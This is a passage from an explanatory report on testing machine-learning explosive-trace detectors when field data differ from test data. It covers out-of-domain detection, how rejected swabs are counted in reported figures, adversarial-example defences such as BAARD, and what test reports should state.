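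Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025) test only whether accuracy has fallen by more than a stated margin in *Suitability Filter*. They train a small model to predict whether each of the classifier's answers is right, using signals such as the classifier's confidence. They apply this model to the labelled test data and the unlabelled field data, then compare its average prediction on the two sets. The filter reports "suitable" if the data show that the fall is within the margin, and "inconclusive" otherwise. Suppose the margin is 3 percentage points and the estimated fall is 2. With a standard error of 0.4 points, the upper 95% bound on the fall is 2.7, so the filter reports "suitable". With a standard error of 0.8, the bound is 3.3, so the result is "inconclusive".

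On one collection of satellite images, the filter detected every drop in accuracy of more than 3%. But Pouget and colleagues acknowledge that the predicted chances of being right must be accurate in the field as well as in the test, and that nobody can ensure this without making assumptions about how the field and the test differ.

Other methods estimate accuracy from how often several models agree, although the models may all make the same mistake. *ODP-Bench* (2025), which compares methods of predicting performance under shift, found that the calibration assumption behind one agreement method failed on two shifted image collections. The method's predictions still had rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.98 with true performance. A buyer could use such a ranking to choose between detectors, but it wouldn't show whether the best one is good enough.

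A more cautious method trains a second model to agree with the classifier on the original data and disagree with it as much as possible on the new data. The largest disagreement found helps to bound the classifier's error rate on the new data, so the bound may be too optimistic if training misses a larger one. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) repeated earlier experiments on 11 image data sets with a new training objective and reported better estimates of the largest disagreement.

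### Why unlabelled data are not enough

Suppose 20 of an airport's 10,000 field swabs have an unfamiliar spectrum and score below the alarm threshold. The detector was correct if they all carry a new hand cream, but it missed 20 threats if they all carry a new explosive. The spectra and scores are identical in both cases, so no method that uses only these can distinguish them. Another million swabs would give a more precise estimate of how common the spectrum is, but would not show what causes it.

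In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of this for classifiers that return a set of possible labels, as conformal prediction does. They constructed two field populations with the same unlabelled inputs but different true labels. Even with unlimited unlabelled data, any method that is reliable for every class in both populations must return unnecessarily large sets in at least one of them.

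Assumptions can remove the difficulty by ruling out one of the two populations. If we assume covariate shift, for instance, a spectrum that indicated hand cream in the test still indicates hand cream in the field. This doesn't help with a spectrum that never appeared in the test. Testers also can't easily check which assumption is right. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that unlabelled data generally make it difficult or impossible to identify the type of shift.

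The alternative is to label some field inputs. Han and colleagues give a procedure that makes no assumption about the shift and uses the binomial distribution, much as a test campaign does. For the sets to include the true label for at least 90% of explosives and 90% of harmless swabs, with 95% confidence, the procedure needs at least 42 labelled field samples of each class. With fewer explosives, it has to keep "explosive" as a possible label for every swab, which meets the reliability requirement but means no swab can be cleared. An airport could label 42 harmless swabs in an afternoon, but it has no field explosives to label.

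### What to do with an input outside the domain

A detector that finds an input outside its domain can raise an alarm, let the input pass, decline to answer or refer the input to a person. The option of declining dates back to work by Chow in 1957, according to Dadalto and colleagues. The choice of response affects the reported results as well as security.

Suppose testers try a detector on 1,000 threats and 10,000 harmless swabs. The domain measure accepts 800 of the threats and rejects 200. The detector would alarm on 760 of the accepted threats and 100 of the rejected ones. The measure accepts 9,500 of the harmless swabs and rejects 500, and the detector would alarm on 100 in each group. Assume that a person who examines the rejected swabs recognises 80% of the threats and wrongly flags 4% of the harmless swabs.

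| Treatment of rejected swabs | Probability of detection | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the domain measure | 86% | 2.0% |
| Alarm on all of them | 96% | 6.0% |
| Let all of them pass | 76% | 1.0% |
| Decline to answer and leave them out of the results | 95% | 1.1% |
| Refer them to a person | 92% | 1.2% |

The classifier and the samples are the same in every row. Leaving out the rejected swabs gives the most attractive pair of figures, but it ignores a fifth of the threats. A buyer who sees "95% detection and 1.1% false alarms" also needs to know that the domain measure accepted 80% of threats and 95% of harmless swabs. Coverage across all 11,000 swabs is 94%, which hides the lower coverage of threats because most of the swabs were harmless.

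Referral looks like a good compromise here, but the figures for the officer's performance need testing too. An officer who examines 500 harmless swabs for every few threats, or for none at all, may stop looking carefully. The false-alarm rate of 1.2% also does not include the work of examining the 5% of harmless swabs that the domain measure rejects.

### When an opponent chooses the input

Attackers can choose inputs that a detector misses, so neither a high average detection rate nor high average coverage shows how likely they are to succeed. A conformal guarantee also fails against them, because an input designed to fool the detector is not exchangeable with the calibration data.

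Researchers study this problem with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer. *Intriguing Usage of Applicability Domain* (Chang, Dost and colleagues, 2021) proposed a defence called BAARD, based directly on Hanser's three questions about applicability, reliability and decidability. The published version is *BAARD* (Chang, Dost and colleagues, 2023).

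1. Applicability: compare each descriptor of the input with its average among training examples of the predicted class, and record the largest difference in standard deviations.
2. Reliability: compute the average distance to the nearest training examples of the predicted class, using five for images.
3. Decidability: find the nearest training examples of any class, using 100 for images, and check whether the classifier's probability for its answer is unusual compared with its probabilities for them.
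4. Combine the three scores into one with logistic regression and reject the input if the result is too high.

The comparison with the predicted class is important. If an attacker alters a picture of a 4 so that the classifier labels it a 3, the result may still be an ordinary picture of a digit, but it is probably an odd-looking 3.

The table shows the share of altered photographs that BAARD and two other defences detected when each defence wrongly rejected 5% of unaltered ones. The attacks limited either how much any single pixel could change or the combined size of all the changes.

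| Alteration | BAARD | Feature squeezing | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, limited for each pixel | 35.4% | 75.7% | 95.2% |
| Large, limited for each pixel | 100% | 24.7% | 0.2% |
| Small, limited in total | 16.4% | 78.8% | 95.5% |
| Large, limited in total | 96.1% | 42.5% | 2.6% |

BAARD was excellent at finding large changes but poor at finding small ones, as we might expect from a method based largely on distance. The other two defences were poor at finding large changes. An attacker who knew which defence was in use could choose the size of change it detects poorly. On a data set of breast-cancer measurements, BAARD detected only 22% of small changes and 8% of large ones from one attack.

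A score depends on how rejected inputs are counted. The 2021 version, for example, counted an attacked input as a success if the classifier got it right or BAARD rejected it. By that measure, a defence that rejected everything would score 100%, so the share of ordinary inputs it rejects is just as important.

For the 2023 version, Chang and colleagues designed an attack against their own defence. It moves an input towards a nearby training example and tries to copy the classifier's output for that example. The attack fooled the classifier and could get past the applicability or decidability check, but the team reports that it didn't get past all three checks together. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the designers ran the test themselves and another attacker might find a better method. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) tested a later detector of adversarial images in a similar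 way. With the detector working alone at a 5% false-alarm rate, the system kept only 21% to 23% accuracy under an attack that took the detector into account.

Image research usually requires an altered picture to look much the same to a person as the original. Chang and colleagues show that without this limit their attack can turn one picture into a copy of another, which BAARD would have no basis for rejecting. A bomb-maker faces a different limit, because the explosive has to work but its spectrum can look like anything. If someone finds an explosive mixture whose spectrum matches that of hand cream, every domain measure based on the spectrum will accept it as an ordinary harmless swab. Making such a mixture may be very difficult, and the attacker may have no detector to practise on. Testers can find out how difficult it is only by asking skilled people to try.

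### What a test report should state

A buyer can judge whether a result applies to a particular airport only if the report describes in enough detail what the testers did. The table below lists the main details, with invented examples.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Explosives, amounts, surfaces, machines, dates and number of independent batches | Two explosives, 100 nanograms each, on three surfaces; 60 swabs from 12 batches; one machine, in March |
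| Domain measure | Descriptors, reference data, formula and threshold, all fixed before the trials | Average distance to the five nearest swabs, using the whole spectrum; threshold at the 95th percentile |
| Coverage | Share of test threats and blanks close to the training data; share of field swabs close to the test data; treatment of the rest | 58 of 60 threats, 57 of 60 blanks and 88% of 5,000 airport swabs; the detector alarms on the rest |
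| Margins | Distance of the scores from the threshold in each condition, including the worst score | Threshold 5; lowest threat score 6.1, on surface C |
| Untested conditions | What may occur in use but not in the trials | Wet swabs, amounts above 1 microgram, other explosives, summer humidity |

Current guidance on testing learned systems covers parts of this list. The closest match is probably *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*, by Smith, Martinez and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. They advise assessors to use statistical tests to compare the training and evaluation data with data from the place of use, to report results separately for important subgroups, and to state what they could not assess and the resulting risk. They rate access to the training data as critical for assessing performance. Without it, the testers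 in the example couldn't tell how many of their threats were close to the training data, and they should state this in their report.

Their scheme rates a system's data as low risk only if, among other things, the training and evaluation data match what the system is expected to encounter in use. An explosives agency can check this for harmless swabs but not for threats, so it should rate the two separately. Anderson, Stewart and colleagues (2023), in *Testing and Evaluation of Data Analytic Approaches for Nonproliferation*, describe a similar difficulty in the search for secret nuclear activity, where events can be too rare to assemble a representative evaluation set. They add that repeated evaluation on the same scarce data tends to leak information into development and inflate the results.

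MIT Lincoln Laboratory's recommendations for the US Department of Defense (2021) say that evaluators must tell operators under which conditions they tested a model. They also recommend testing on data that deliberately differ from the training data, which would show how quickly performance falls as the difference grows. *Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Adel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025), guidance from the UK's National Physical Laboratory, does not cover how to design or carry out data collection. Developers could therefore follow its advice on checking and cleaning data and still have a test set that contains the wrong explosives.

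Field records need the same care as test results. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes an "evaluation contract" that states what was measured, how many opportunities it had to occur, where the system operated and what it is being compared with. The paper's main example is automated driving, where a company may report more crashes simply because its cars drove further. Similarly, an airport that records twice as many alarms as another may have a worse detector, twice as many travellers or a lower alarm threshold.

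At a 2021 workshop, European aviation-security officials and industry experts agreed that approval should ensure that an algorithm works once airports have installed it (European Civil Aviation Conference, ECAC, 2021). No report written before installation can ensure this alone, because passengers, machines and threats all change. Hodge and colleagues therefore recommend deciding in advance how to respond when monitoring raises an alert. For the detector in the table, the agency might repeat the blank trials if coverage of airport swabs falls below 80%, and the threat trials whenever the manufacturer changes the software or intelligence agencies report a new explosive.
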